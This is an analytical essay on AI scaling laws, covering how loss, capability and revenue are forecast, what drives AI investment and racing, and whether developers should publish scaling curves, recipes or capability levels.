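L(C) = 1.7 + 1,070 × C^(−0.155)

Raising compute from 10^24 to 10^25 operations lowers the loss from 1.90 to 1.84, and another tenfold increase lowers it to 1.80. Each step removes about 30 per cent of the remaining gap between the loss and its floor.

OpenAI published the best-known forecast of this kind in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). It predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) recount in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* that the second forecast used models with a thousandth of the compute, and that the average across problems was predictable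 even though results on individual problems sometimes got worse with scale.

Forecasts of the next few years are much less reliable than forecasts of the next training run. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the testing organisation METR, found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Extending the earlier trend would have predicted a seventh of the actual improvement. Some of the change may be an artefact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects one, and that OpenAI admits its test data are limited. But a sudden change in the trend is compatible with a scaling law,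 because a developer can add compute faster or change its training recipe at any time, and rivals would have to know about those choices to forecast the result.

### How much of the progress comes from compute

Changes of recipe turn out to matter about as much as compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into one scale of capability, using results from 179 models. They then fitted

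capability = k × ln(compute) + b

where b measures the quality of the training methods. They estimated k from three families of Llama models, since models within a family share a recipe, and got an average of 0.168. Ten times the compute therefore adds about 0.39 units. The most capable models improved by 0.55 units a year, and better methods alone would have added about 0.30 of that.

The compute needed to reach a given capability fell about sixfold a year. This estimate is very uncertain, ranging from no improvement to fiftyfold, mainly because k differs between the Llama families. A developer that knows its own k can still plan a training run. An outsider trying to predict how good a rival's next model will be has to guess how far the rival's methods have advanced. If those methods cut the compute needed about sixfold a year, a good estimate of the rival's chips does not help much.

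In a December 2026 post on Anthropic's models, Jared Kaplan likewise attributes most of the growth in capability to algorithmic progress, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the post. As a result, he writes, a model's loss is now a much better guide to its ability than its training compute. Outsiders have generally overestimated the compute behind Anthropic's models. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single training run exceeding that figure, even if it didn't limit its own pace.

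This weakens the fourth meaning of predictability, in which rivals can infer each other's position from visible inputs. Compute still matters, and Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it. Much of a developer's compute therefore goes to searching for better methods, and developers cannot use a scaling law to forecast what they will find.

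### From loss to capability

Researchers disagree about how well anyone can forecast scores on particular tests. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined published data and found a close fit to a simple scaling trend only 39 per cent of the time. They also found that apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend.

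Krajewski and colleagues, at Apple, got better results by skipping the loss and predicting accuracy, Q, directly from compute:

−ln(Q) = A / C^α

If a model gets 40 per cent of answers right and one with ten times the compute gets 50 per cent, the formula predicts 59 per cent for a model with a hundred times the compute of the first. The formula was fitted to small runs on 12 benchmarks and then predicted scores for runs up to 6.7 times larger. The average error was 2 percentage points, ranging from 0.5 on a science test to 5.6 on school mathematics problems. That is accurate enough to plan with, but the training recipe was fixed and the largest runs used about 4 × 10^22 operations, roughly 1/2,500 of 10^26.

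Predicting capability from loss seems to depend on a fixed training recipe. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes earlier work in which loss tracked capability across changes in model size and design, as long as the training data stayed the same. Rival companies train on different data, so their models could have the same loss but different capabilities.

Finished models also go through further training after the loss has been measured. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) therefore used data on about 7,000 models to estimate the best score finished models reach at each level of compute. They fitted the relationship to models from one period and checked it against models from the next. The relationship barely changed on four of six benchmarks. On hard mathematics problems, the best score at a given level of compute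 kept rising as developers found better ways to train for them. Most of the checks looked only about three months ahead, and including compute in the forecast reduced the average calibration error only moderately, from 3.6 to 2.2 per cent.

Reinforcement learning has caused the largest surprises. Loss does not reflect it, and the figures that 机器之心 reproduces from Kaplan's post show how much this matters, using Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks:

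| OpenAI model | Loss before reinforcement learning | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 clearly has the lowest loss in the table but ranks third in capability. A forecast based on loss would not have predicted o1, the first of OpenAI's "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Three successive Claude Sonnet models had the same loss, but their capability index rose from 130 to 140.5.

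Even with a perfect forecast of a model's average capability, developers would not know which specific tasks it could do. Mowshowitz quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

### Extending the trend in capability

A forecaster can extend the trend in capability over time without considering its causes. Ho and colleagues tested this with a hypothetical forecast made in September 2024, which they chose as the hardest case. The forecast would have been slightly too low, probably because reasoning models arrived just afterwards. The trend has also changed pace. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that its capability index has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 a year for other models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of acceleration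 in three of four measures.

When growth is exponential, small differences in the growth rate lead to large differences in forecasts. METR measures how long software tasks take a skilled person and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), this length doubles every 196 days if the trend starts in 2019, every 131 days if it starts in 2023 and every 89 days if it starts in 2024. The length was about 5.3 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, the leading model at the time. Extending the three trends from there for a year gives roughly 19, 37 or 90 hours.

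In January 2026, a METR researcher made such a forecast, with a median of 24 hours by the end of the year. By February, a new model had reached about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, published on Planned Obsolescence, the researcher raised the forecast to more than 100 hours and doubted that anyone could still measure it, because so few tasks were hard enough. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), also at METR, were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

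Nearly all of these errors are in the same direction. Forecasters who trusted steady progress were right that it would continue but wrong about how fast. A developer deciding whether to stay in the race needs to know whether progress will continue, while developers trying to agree on a date for slowing down need to know its speed.

### From capability to revenue

Nobody has published a scaling law for revenue. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that scaling laws have informed major investment decisions, even though the technical measures they predict may not translate into economic returns. Its example is GPT-4.5, which improved about as much as the scaling laws implied, but OpenAI discontinued it.

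Benchmarks can also exaggerate how useful a model is. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two at the top of Epoch's capability index. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared task lengths inferred from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. At an 80 per cent success rate, the inferred lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The comparison is rough because the two kinds of task differ a lot. But if customers' tasks resembled the internal ones, a company that used the benchmark trend to estimate how much work it could sell would badly overestimate it.

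Revenue has been much more erratic than loss. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), which draws on a securities filing, puts Anthropic's revenue for that quarter at $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Revenue grew about 47 per cent from the previous quarter, after growing about 144 per cent the quarter before. At the earlier rate, it would have reached about $28 billion. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune summarised. OpenAI released its strongest public model during those months. However, two months is a short time, and OpenAI disputes that its growth has stalled.

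Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, attributes the apparent acceleration in the leading developers' revenue to Anthropic, and suggests that Anthropic may slow to the industry's average now that it has caught up with OpenAI. If so, part of its growth came from its position relative to a rival. A developer can use a scaling law to forecast how much better its own next model will be, but its income also depends on how good its competitors' models are, which is the least predictable part of the chain from compute to profit.

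### How long an advantage lasts

The lead from extra compute is easier to estimate and seems to be short. In Ho and colleagues' formula, doubling compute adds 0.168 × ln(2), or about 0.12 units of capability. The capability of the best models rises by that much in about two and a half months, so a developer with twice its rival's compute and the same methods would be about that far ahead. Ho and colleagues estimate that the leading developers are within a year of each other, and more likely within a few months.

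Gundlach and colleagues argue that such leads will also matter less. They compare a "meek" developer that always spends $1,000 on training with a leader that starts with the same budget and multiplies it by about 3.6 every year. For both, cheaper hardware and better methods make each dollar about 3.9 times as productive each year. The leader pulls ahead at first, but the scaling law sets a minimum loss, and the gap narrows because the leader approaches that minimum sooner. With their figures, the gap in loss peaks at about 0.20 after three and a third years and falls to 0.09 after ten, when the leader is spending more than 300,000 times as much.

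In the same model, the meek developer falls further behind in time even as its models get closer to the leader's in quality. It reaches the leader's year-five loss in year ten, a delay of five years, and the leader's year-ten loss in year nineteen, a delay of nine. Quality probably matters more for selling a chatbot, but the delay matters more when a prize goes to whoever first reaches some threshold, such as automating AI research. In that case, diminishing returns help the follower little.

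The result also depends on followers getting the leader's methods, which developers try to prevent. For example, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence to avoid speeding up other developers. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether their model applies to reinforcement learning, where models can learn things that human text does not contain. They also point out that a tiny difference in quality can decide a contest between adversaries. In their data on real models, the gap between the best models and cheap ones has narrowed sharply, but the gap between the best models and small ones looks constant or may be growing.

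In contest theory terms, this means that an advantage in compute is less decisive than a scaling law alone would suggest. By Ho and colleagues' central estimate, a developer whose methods were a year ahead could match a rival with six times its compute.

### The case that scaling laws drive investment

In *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, Bowman (2023) built on Ganguli and colleagues' argument that scaling laws make large training runs easier to justify. Research teams can propose projects costing many millions of dollars with reasonable confidence that the result will be commercially valuable. Bowman pointed to the first three GPT models, which OpenAI built in much the same way while increasing the compute about 20,000-fold. The first could barely write a coherent passage, while the third could do many tasks it had never been trained for.

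Bowman also conceded that developers cannot tell which new abilities a larger model will have, and likened such a model to a "mystery box". The reasoning therefore assumes that those abilities will be worth more than the model cost, which no scaling law establishes. That assumption held for GPT-3 and GPT-4, but apparently not for GPT-4.5.

The evidence for the claim is weaker than the reasoning. Ganguli and colleagues cite the burst of models that followed GPT-3, and Bowman cites examples of what scale had achieved. Bowman, like Ganguli and colleagues, was working at Anthropic and was close to the decisions, so both works are good evidence of how developers justify a training run. However, neither compares investment with and without a forecast.

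The timing gives one rough test. Kaplan and colleagues published their scaling law in January 2020, and ChatGPT showed how many people wanted to use a language model in November 2022. Alphabet, which owns Google, and Meta both build their own models and data centres. They reported the following capital spending, which includes much that has nothing to do with AI:

| Year | Alphabet | Meta |
|---|---|---|
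| 2022 | $31 billion | $32 billion |
| 2023 | $32 billion | $28 billion |
| 2024 | $53 billion | $39 billion |
| 2025 | $91 billion | $72 billion |

Spending rose sharply about four years after the scaling law was published and only about one year after ChatGPT was released. Scaling laws may still have influenced the spending, since data centres take time to plan. But on this evidence, the scaling law was at most a necessary condition for the rise, and ChatGPT's popularity contributed more to it.

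### When confidence in scaling fell

If investment depended on faith in scaling laws, spending should have weakened when that faith did. In November 2024, news outlets reported that OpenAI and other developers were getting smaller gains than they had hoped from larger pretraining runs. In January 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) described growing evidence that pretraining "may be hitting a wall".

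On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that performed nearly as well as OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek had put the cost of the final training run for the underlying model at under $6 million, excluding earlier research. On 27 January, the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value as investors wondered whether AI would need as many chips as they had expected.

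The companies buying the chips did not cut back. Meta announced a 2025 budget of $60 billion to $65 billion three days before Nvidia's shares fell, and confirmed it two days after. Alphabet announced a budget of about $75 billion in early February. Both then spent more than planned, as the table shows.

The doubts did affect what developers spent the money on. Mowshowitz notes that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and concludes that nearly all of their progress came from later stages of training. OpenAI had shown with o1 in September 2024 that results also improved steadily with more reinforcement learning and more time to think, which gave developers a second trend to follow after they had lost some confidence in the first. Progress in capabilities had not slowed either. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped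 up* dates a 90 per cent acceleration to April 2024, months before the talk of a wall.

These episodes show that total investment did not depend on confidence in pretraining, but they don't show what would happen if developers lost confidence in every kind of scaling, which has not happened since ChatGPT. The doubts about pretraining were also brief, and companies cannot easily cancel half-built data centres.

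DeepSeek's release lowered the estimated cost of catching up. It did not make returns to compute harder to forecast, and if anything it confirmed that reinforcement learning worked. In the contest models, narrowing the gap between unequal rivals can raise total spending, which is consistent with the rise in spending after the release. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, offered a simpler explanation at the time, which was that people use more AI as it gets cheaper.

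### Other reasons to spend

Customer demand is the most obvious alternative to racing as an explanation for this spending, and the evidence for it has grown stronger. Anthropic's revenue rose about twelvefold in a year. The company had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, after a profit in the second, and mainly blamed expensive short-term contracts for compute. A company that has to pay extra for compute at short notice has probably underestimated demand. But demand for a developer's model depends partly on whether it is better than competing models, so some of the spending justified by demand would still be racing.

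Cheap borrowing does not explain how the boom began. The US central bank kept its main interest rate above 5 per cent from May 2023 until September 2024, and Alphabet and Meta paid for most of their investment out of profits. Borrowing has since become more important. Reuters reports in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026) that the largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. Investors' willingness to lend now helps determine how much the industry can build, and a good record of technical forecasts may be one reason they lend.

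The effect of national rivalry on investment is harder to isolate. The US president announced Stargate, a private plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres for OpenAI, at the White House the day after China's DeepSeek released R1. Governments can speed up permits and restrict a rival's access to chips. But private companies supply most of the money in the United States, and they would need to expect a return whatever their government wanted. The rivalry may therefore affect what governments allow more than how much companies spend.

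Fear of missing out has the most direct support, because executives have described it themselves. Sundar Pichai of Alphabet told investors in July 2024 that investing too little was dramatically riskier than investing too much. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that being too slow was the bigger risk.

A company can reason this way without an accurate forecast. Suppose a data centre costs 100 and will be worth 300 if demand arrives and 40 if it doesn't. Building it is worthwhile on average if the chance of demand is above 23 per cent. If staying out would also let a rival take existing business worth 100 when demand arrives, the threshold falls to 17 per cent. A company could therefore build even if it believed it would probably lose money. It would not build if it knew in advance that demand would not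 arrive, so better forecasts of commercial value would sometimes reduce this kind of spending.

Developers do not base every decision on rivalry. 机器之心 reports that in November 2026 Anthropic postponed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. The delay is short and affects only one training run, so the company's long-term compute contracts are a better indication of how much compute it expects to need.

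A combination of these motives best fits the record. Scaling laws convinced technical staff that larger models would be better, and product sales convinced companies that better models would be profitable. Because companies could not tell how large the profits would be or who would earn them, the fear of being left behind could push them to spend even more. Predictable capability gains combined with uncertainty about profits may encourage more spending than either would alone.

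### Whether the spending is too high

The sums are large compared with current revenue. Anthropic's filing disclosed about $895 billion in future commitments, mostly for compute and infrastructure, which is about 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Its net loss for the quarter was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on convertible notes that had little to do with its operations. OpenAI's position looks weaker. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) that the company had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of about $10 billion. That is a loss of slightly more than a dollar for each dollar of revenue, compared with about three cents at Anthropic.

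In November 2026, the Bank of England warned about what would happen if the expected profits failed to appear. Its Financial Stability Report described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which would make it easier for trouble at one company to spread. It also judged that share prices still looked stretched on some measures and depended on AI delivering those profits. This is evidence of financial risk, but a risky investment can still be worth making, and one that ruins its investors can leave behind infrastructure that others use cheaply.

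Whether developers are overinvesting depends on whose gains and losses are counted. Investors need future revenue to cover the commitments, and a company whose revenue can grow by 144 per cent in one quarter and 47 per cent in the next cannot predict with much confidence whether it will. For the developers as a group, spending is wasted if it only takes customers from one another or repeats one another's work. Some waste of this kind is very likely, because several companies are training similar models a few months apart, but none of the published accounts separates it from spending that improves the technology or meets new demand. An assessment for society as a whole would also have to include the benefits to users and the harm that accidents might cause, neither of which appears in a company's accounts.

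## What follows for publishing scaling results

Most of what outsiders know about scaling comes from documents that developers chose to publish. Publishing more could intensify racing or help restrain it, depending on what the documents reveal and who learns from them.

### Four kinds of disclosure

A developer can disclose its recipe, its forecast, its current level or its inputs.

The recipe is the knowledge of how to turn compute into a good model, such as Hoffmann and colleagues' finding that model size and data should grow together. Publishing it mainly helps trailing developers and newcomers, who no longer have to discover it themselves. It also makes a rival's position easier to predict, because developers who share a recipe differ mostly in their compute, which outsiders can partly see. In most of the race models, a shared recipe increases racing because it makes entry easier and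 brings rivals closer together. In Grossman and Shapiro's example, total spending rose more than fourfold when the follower caught up. In Gan's model, racing decreases if every company publishes every finding at once, but not if only one company publishes.

A scaling forecast predicts what a training run of a given size should deliver. It helps investors, suppliers and doubtful rivals judge whether the spending will pay off, so they have less to gain by waiting. In the basic contest model, forecasts don't change average spending, because good news raises it as much as bad news lowers it. But when entry is costly, a favorable forecast can start a race by drawing in a second firm.

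Developers are more likely to publish good news than bad, but the neutral result still holds if readers account for the results they have not seen. In the earlier example, two firms each spend 25 without a forecast on a technology that has an even chance of being worth 200 or nothing. Suppose there is an even chance that some laboratory has tested the technology, and that the laboratory publishes only successes. Each firm then spends 50 after a published success. If the firms hear nothing, they should lower the chance that the technology works to one in three and spend about 17 each, which brings each firm's average back to 25. If they instead ignore the silence and keep spending 25, the average rises to 31.

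The current level is how good a developer's best models are, including those it has not released. Disclosing it makes the developer's position more predictable, and its rivals learn the most from the disclosure. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, states feel less pressure to race when they learn that the gap between them is wide, but are more tempted to cut safety when they learn that they are nearly equal, especially when luck matters little. Disclosure also shortens the detection lag, which usually makes mutual restraint easier.

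Inputs, meaning the compute a developer has used or plans to use, help rivals and suppliers predict where it will be next year. Hinnosaar's result suggests that disclosing them is dangerous, since total spending rises when later firms can see what earlier ones have spent. How a company divides its compute may be more useful to rivals who want restraint than how much it has. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every computing job, have auditors check the logs, and publish only the totals for each use. In their illustration, capabilities research takes 66 per cent of compute without pacing and 20 per cent with it. They think basic logs would not withstand determined cheating, but that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent.

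### From open papers to selective disclosure

In 2017 the leading AI companies still published most of their research. Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, described researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presenting their latest work at conferences, sometimes with the code. The companies allowed this partly to recruit researchers, who prefer employers that let them build a public reputation. In 2020 OpenAI published its scaling law and the size, training data and compute of GPT-3. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues corrected OpenAI's estimate of how to divide compute between model size and training data, in a paper that any rival could use.

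Publishing practice changed with the GPT-4 report of March 2023, in which OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method, citing competition and safety. The report included OpenAI's successful forecast of GPT-4's loss, but the chart gave compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's. Readers could see that such forecasts worked at the largest scale, but not how to make one. The next month, Bowman wrote in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* that developers no longer generally disclosed the techniques behind their newest models. Anthropic said that year that it rarely published capabilities research, to avoid speeding up progress, and Demis Hassabis suggested that the industry's open culture might have to end.

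In 2026 developers began to disclose their levels and some of their inputs, but kept their recipes secret. In September Anthropic published how much of its research AI systems carried out, how well it oversaw its AI agents and how it allocated compute. In November Pachocki published OpenAI's loss curve. He accepted that this would give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" because he thought shared safety measures were more urgent. Cotra and colleagues count 13 models on the curve, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Mowshowitz called on Anthropic and Google to do the same, and Anthropic did four days later.

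Both companies included models they had not released. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's strongest internal model in November scored 186.3 on its capability index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its best public model. The gap equals about two months of progress at the rate Anthropic's public models improved between June and September, so a rival who judged Anthropic by its public models would have underestimated it by about two months.

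Both companies' curves plot loss against time, so they are not scaling laws. A rival can see how quickly a developer improved but not how much compute each improvement took. The figures are also not comparable across companies, though Larsen, Lifland and Westover think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026).

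Disclosing a capability level together with the input used to reach it can reveal something about the recipe. When Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, it also showed competitors that its methods were more efficient than they had assumed. A smaller company could take this as a sign that the frontier was within its reach. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, backslashN (2026) points out a problem for Plan A, a proposal to make algorithmic progress public. The proposal relies on inspectors monitoring every computing cluster large enough to exploit that progress. If smaller clusters are enough, publishing recipes becomes more dangerous. A commenter cautions that Anthropic's statement covers only most of its models, so the strongest may have used more operations.

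### Bostrom's case against open recipes

Bostrom's main worry is that openness would leave developers closer together in the last stage of a race. If every developer has the same algorithms, only compute and data separate them, and more developers can build models near the frontier. A leader might find that its system needs six more months of safety work that it could not have started earlier. With a year's lead it could do the work and still finish first, but with a month's lead it would have to choose between skipping the work and letting a less careful rival win. The same applies to safety measures that make a system slower or less capable.

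Bostrom also suggests that openness can reduce the advantage of size. If each group must make every discovery itself, doubling a group's size would more than double its odds of winning. If all groups build on shared knowledge and the winner adds only the last idea, doubling its size would roughly double its odds. In the contest formula, openness lowers m towards 1, so a group twice as large as its rival might win 67 per cent of the time instead of 80. An open recipe can therefore weaken the incentive to spend by making size less decisive, while also strengthening it by bringing rivals closer. The first effect depends on ideas being the bottleneck. If compute is the bottleneck, the developer with the most chips stays as far ahead as before.

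Secrecy protects safety only if the leader uses its lead to be careful. In Armstrong and colleagues' model the leader always does, because extra speed has no value once it is sure to win. A company with investors could instead use its lead to win more customers. Secrecy also delays rivals less than it seems to, because methods leak. Bostrom accepts a version of this point, arguing that a finding published long before the final stage would probably have reached everyone by then anyway, so publishing early may do little harm.

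That suggests starting open and closing later, but Bostrom notes that this could weaken the goodwill openness can build. Developers who expect to share the benefits have less reason to put speed before safety, but an open policy isn't a credible promise to share if its owner can reverse it.

Bostrom considers openness about safety techniques clearly good, provided it does not reveal too much else. He says openness about capabilities and expected progress has a "mixed effect". It gives society time to prepare, but in some models it makes the race worse.

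### Christiano's case for sharing, and the investment objection

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued in 2023 that evaluators should publish what language models could and could not do, even though this might attract investment. He was then advising the evaluation team that later became METR. He guessed that the benefits were roughly five to ten times as large as the harm from faster progress.

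People who build models already know well what those models can do, so published results mostly inform outsiders. Governments and safety staff respond strongly to clear evidence, and developers who underestimate a model take too few precautions. The people most eager to scale up were already spending so fast that they were short of chips and trained researchers, so more enthusiasm would not speed them up much.

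Christiano also argued that progress now can slow progress later, because it uses up the easy improvements. He guessed that work that brought language-model agents forward by a day in 2023 would delay later progress by about half a day. He also guessed that a day of preparation would be worth at least twice as much once AI was powerful. On those guesses, the half day gained later would be worth at least as much as the day lost in 2023.

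The case against publishing extends an argument made by Ganguli and colleagues and by Bowman. If a forecast persuades managers inside a company to pay for a large training run, publishing it could persuade investors and potential entrants outside. The evidence for this is limited, since Alphabet and Meta made their big spending increases after ChatGPT's release, not soon after the 2020 scaling law was published. But both companies were already developing AI, and the entry-cost model predicts the largest effect on companies that were not, like those that built large language models after GPT-3.

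Christiano's reasoning also applies less well to scaling curves than to test results. A scaling curve helps someone plan a data centre, whereas a list of tasks that a model fails is useful to a regulator but of little help in that planning. Christiano also expected faster progress in the supply of compute to lead to even faster progress later, rather than to an offsetting slowdown. If a published curve led companies to buy existing chips sooner, they might run short afterwards, but if it persuaded investors to fund more chip factories, the acceleration would compound.

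A commenter on *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* agreed that sharing was good overall but rejected Christiano's supporting claim that better agents would make AI safer. Christiano expected agents to work through steps that people could follow. The commenter expected developers to train them end to end with reinforcement learning, which is closer to what has happened since. That weakens the argument for improving agents, but not the argument for sharing information about what agents can do.

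### Disclosure as a move in the race

A company may publish or conceal a result to influence its rivals. In Song and Zhao's model, a firm that solves the first stage of a project late hides its success in the hope that its rival will give up. Suppose the first stage is worth 40 and the second 60, the second costs nothing to attempt, and each firm is about to quit if it has not solved the first. One firm succeeds at the last moment and thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the other has secretly succeeded too. If it hides its success, it therefore expects a 70 per cent chance that the rival will quit and leave it to attempt the second stage alone.

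If the firm discloses, it expects 34 from the first stage (40 if it is alone, 20 if it must share) and 30 from an even race for the second, or 64 in total. If it stays quiet, its rival has a 70 per cent chance of quitting, which would leave the firm the full 100. Otherwise the firm expects half, so staying quiet is worth 85 on average. The firm does better by staying quiet because disclosure would bring a rival that was about to leave back into the race.

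Song and Zhao also list reasons for disclosure that other economists have studied. A firm can publish to show its strength and commitment, to frighten cautious competitors into leaving, or to stop a rival from patenting the same idea. An AI developer that published a very low loss might hope to frighten competitors away. But followers in the Montreal experiment kept chasing until they were far behind, which suggests that the developer should not count on this effect and that publishing a small lead might only make the others work harder.

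Rivals also have to believe the figures. A developer that wants to discourage competitors has a reason to look strong, while one that has agreed to a limit has a reason to look weak. 机器之心 reports Kaplan's argument that a developer can easily make its loss look worse without harming the finished model, for example by changing how it ends pretraining. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never produces the letter Z could be extremely capable, yet its measured loss on ordinary text would be infinite. Customers pay for capability rather than low loss, so to look weak on a broad capability index, a developer would have to sell a worse product or lie.

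### Trading knowledge for restraint

Sharing can also be part of a bargain. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager analyse a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps states with civilian nuclear technology while checking that they don't use it to build weapons.

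They find that when the rewards for winning are high, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. For example, suppose the prize is worth 100, the added danger of a race would reduce each side's payoff by 10, and the laggard would win with probability p. The leader can offer knowledge worth 20 to the laggard, but would lose 25 by sharing it, because doing so would weaken its advantage elsewhere.

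The laggard accepts the pact if 20 is at least its expected gain from racing, 100p − 10, so p can be no higher than 30 per cent. The leader keeps sharing if its expected loss from a race, 100p + 10, is at least 25, so p must be at least 15 per cent. The pact therefore fails if the laggard is close enough to prefer racing, or so far behind that it poses too little threat for the leader to keep sharing. If p is below 10 per cent, the laggard would not race even without a pact, but that threshold falls as the prize grows.

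The leader could offer the laggard money instead of technology, but it might refuse to pay after winning. In Stafford and Trager's model, shared technology keeps the laggard able to resume the race if the leader breaks the agreement. The agreement also does not require perfect monitoring by either side.

Scaling recipes would be a poor thing for a leading developer to offer a laggard in exchange for a promise not to build something, because a better way to train a general-purpose model would also help the laggard build it. A nuclear power, by contrast, can share reactor designs without sharing a bomb. The leader could more safely offer finished medical or scientific tools, cheap access to its models, or safety methods. Public information about capability levels could still help by showing both sides whether the gap between them is in the range where a bargain works.

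### Telling a regulator, an evaluator or a rival

Rivals who want to restrain each other need to know that competitors are keeping their promises, which they can learn without seeing how those competitors' models work. Confidential reporting is meant to provide that assurance without revealing those details.

A regulator can compare reports from several developers, notice that two have made the same discovery, and order them to act. But it may leak the reports or lack the staff to understand them. Bostrom adds that openness about capabilities makes it easier for a government to see when to take over a leading project. A government that did so might then race against other countries.

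Outside evaluators usually can't give orders, but they can look more closely. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk-assessment staff, and 机器之心 reports that OpenAI has made a similar commitment. Larsen and colleagues propose that auditors read the training code and data, and train the model further to reveal any ability the company had hidden.

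METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic is an example of this approach. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it redacted most of the key evidence, but METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Readers got METR's conclusions without technical details a competitor could copy. But they have to trust METR's reading of evidence that, by METR's own account, often had several plausible interpretations, and a rival deciding whether to slow down might want more assurance.

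Developers can also warn each other directly. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposes that whenever a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses certain work and other developers, once notified, pause related work. They resume once they meet agreed safety thresholds. The warning need not explain how the model acquired the capability, but it shows that the capability is achievable, which could encourage a rival that does not intend to pause. Competition law may also restrict what companies can tell each other about their plans.

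### A worked case: one developer finds a steeper curve

Suppose a developer finds a training method that improves faster with scale. In the version of Hoffmann's law used earlier, the part of the loss that compute can remove shrinks with an exponent of 0.155. In pilot runs, the new method matches the old one at 10^22 operations and then improves with an exponent of 0.20. If the trend holds, the old method would need about 7 times as much compute to match the new one at 10^25 operations, and 14 times as much at 10^26. Most improvements in method save closer to a fixed proportion of compute at any scale, but this one is worth more to developers with more compute.

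Now suppose there are two developers, one with 10^25 operations for its next model and one with 10^26. The table shows how far ahead the winner would be, measured in the compute that the old method would need:

| | The smaller developer finds the method | The larger developer finds the method |
|---|---|---|
| Before the discovery | Larger ahead 10 times | Larger ahead 10 times |
| The finder keeps the method secret | Larger ahead 1.3 times | Larger ahead 145 times |
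| The finder publishes it and both use it | Larger ahead 20 times | Larger ahead 20 times |

A smaller developer has a strong commercial reason not to publish, because it would fall further behind than it was before its discovery. A larger one would still be ahead after publishing, but would give up most of the extra lead that could have allowed it to delay. Either way, newcomers would gain, because they could match the old method's best model with about an eighth of the compute. Publishing might therefore ease the race between the two developers while increasing the number of competitors behind them.

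The finder could instead publish the curve and keep the method secret, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. Rivals would learn that a better method existed and start looking for it. In the earlier example, the two firms never began when they gave the method a 30 per cent chance of working, but when they knew it worked, they kept going until one succeeded.

The forecast might also be wrong. Going from 10^22 to 10^26 operations extrapolates the curve by a factor of 10,000, and if the true exponent is 0.18, the method is equivalent to only about a fourfold increase in compute at the larger size. Publishing early could set off a burst of investment based on a few small runs.

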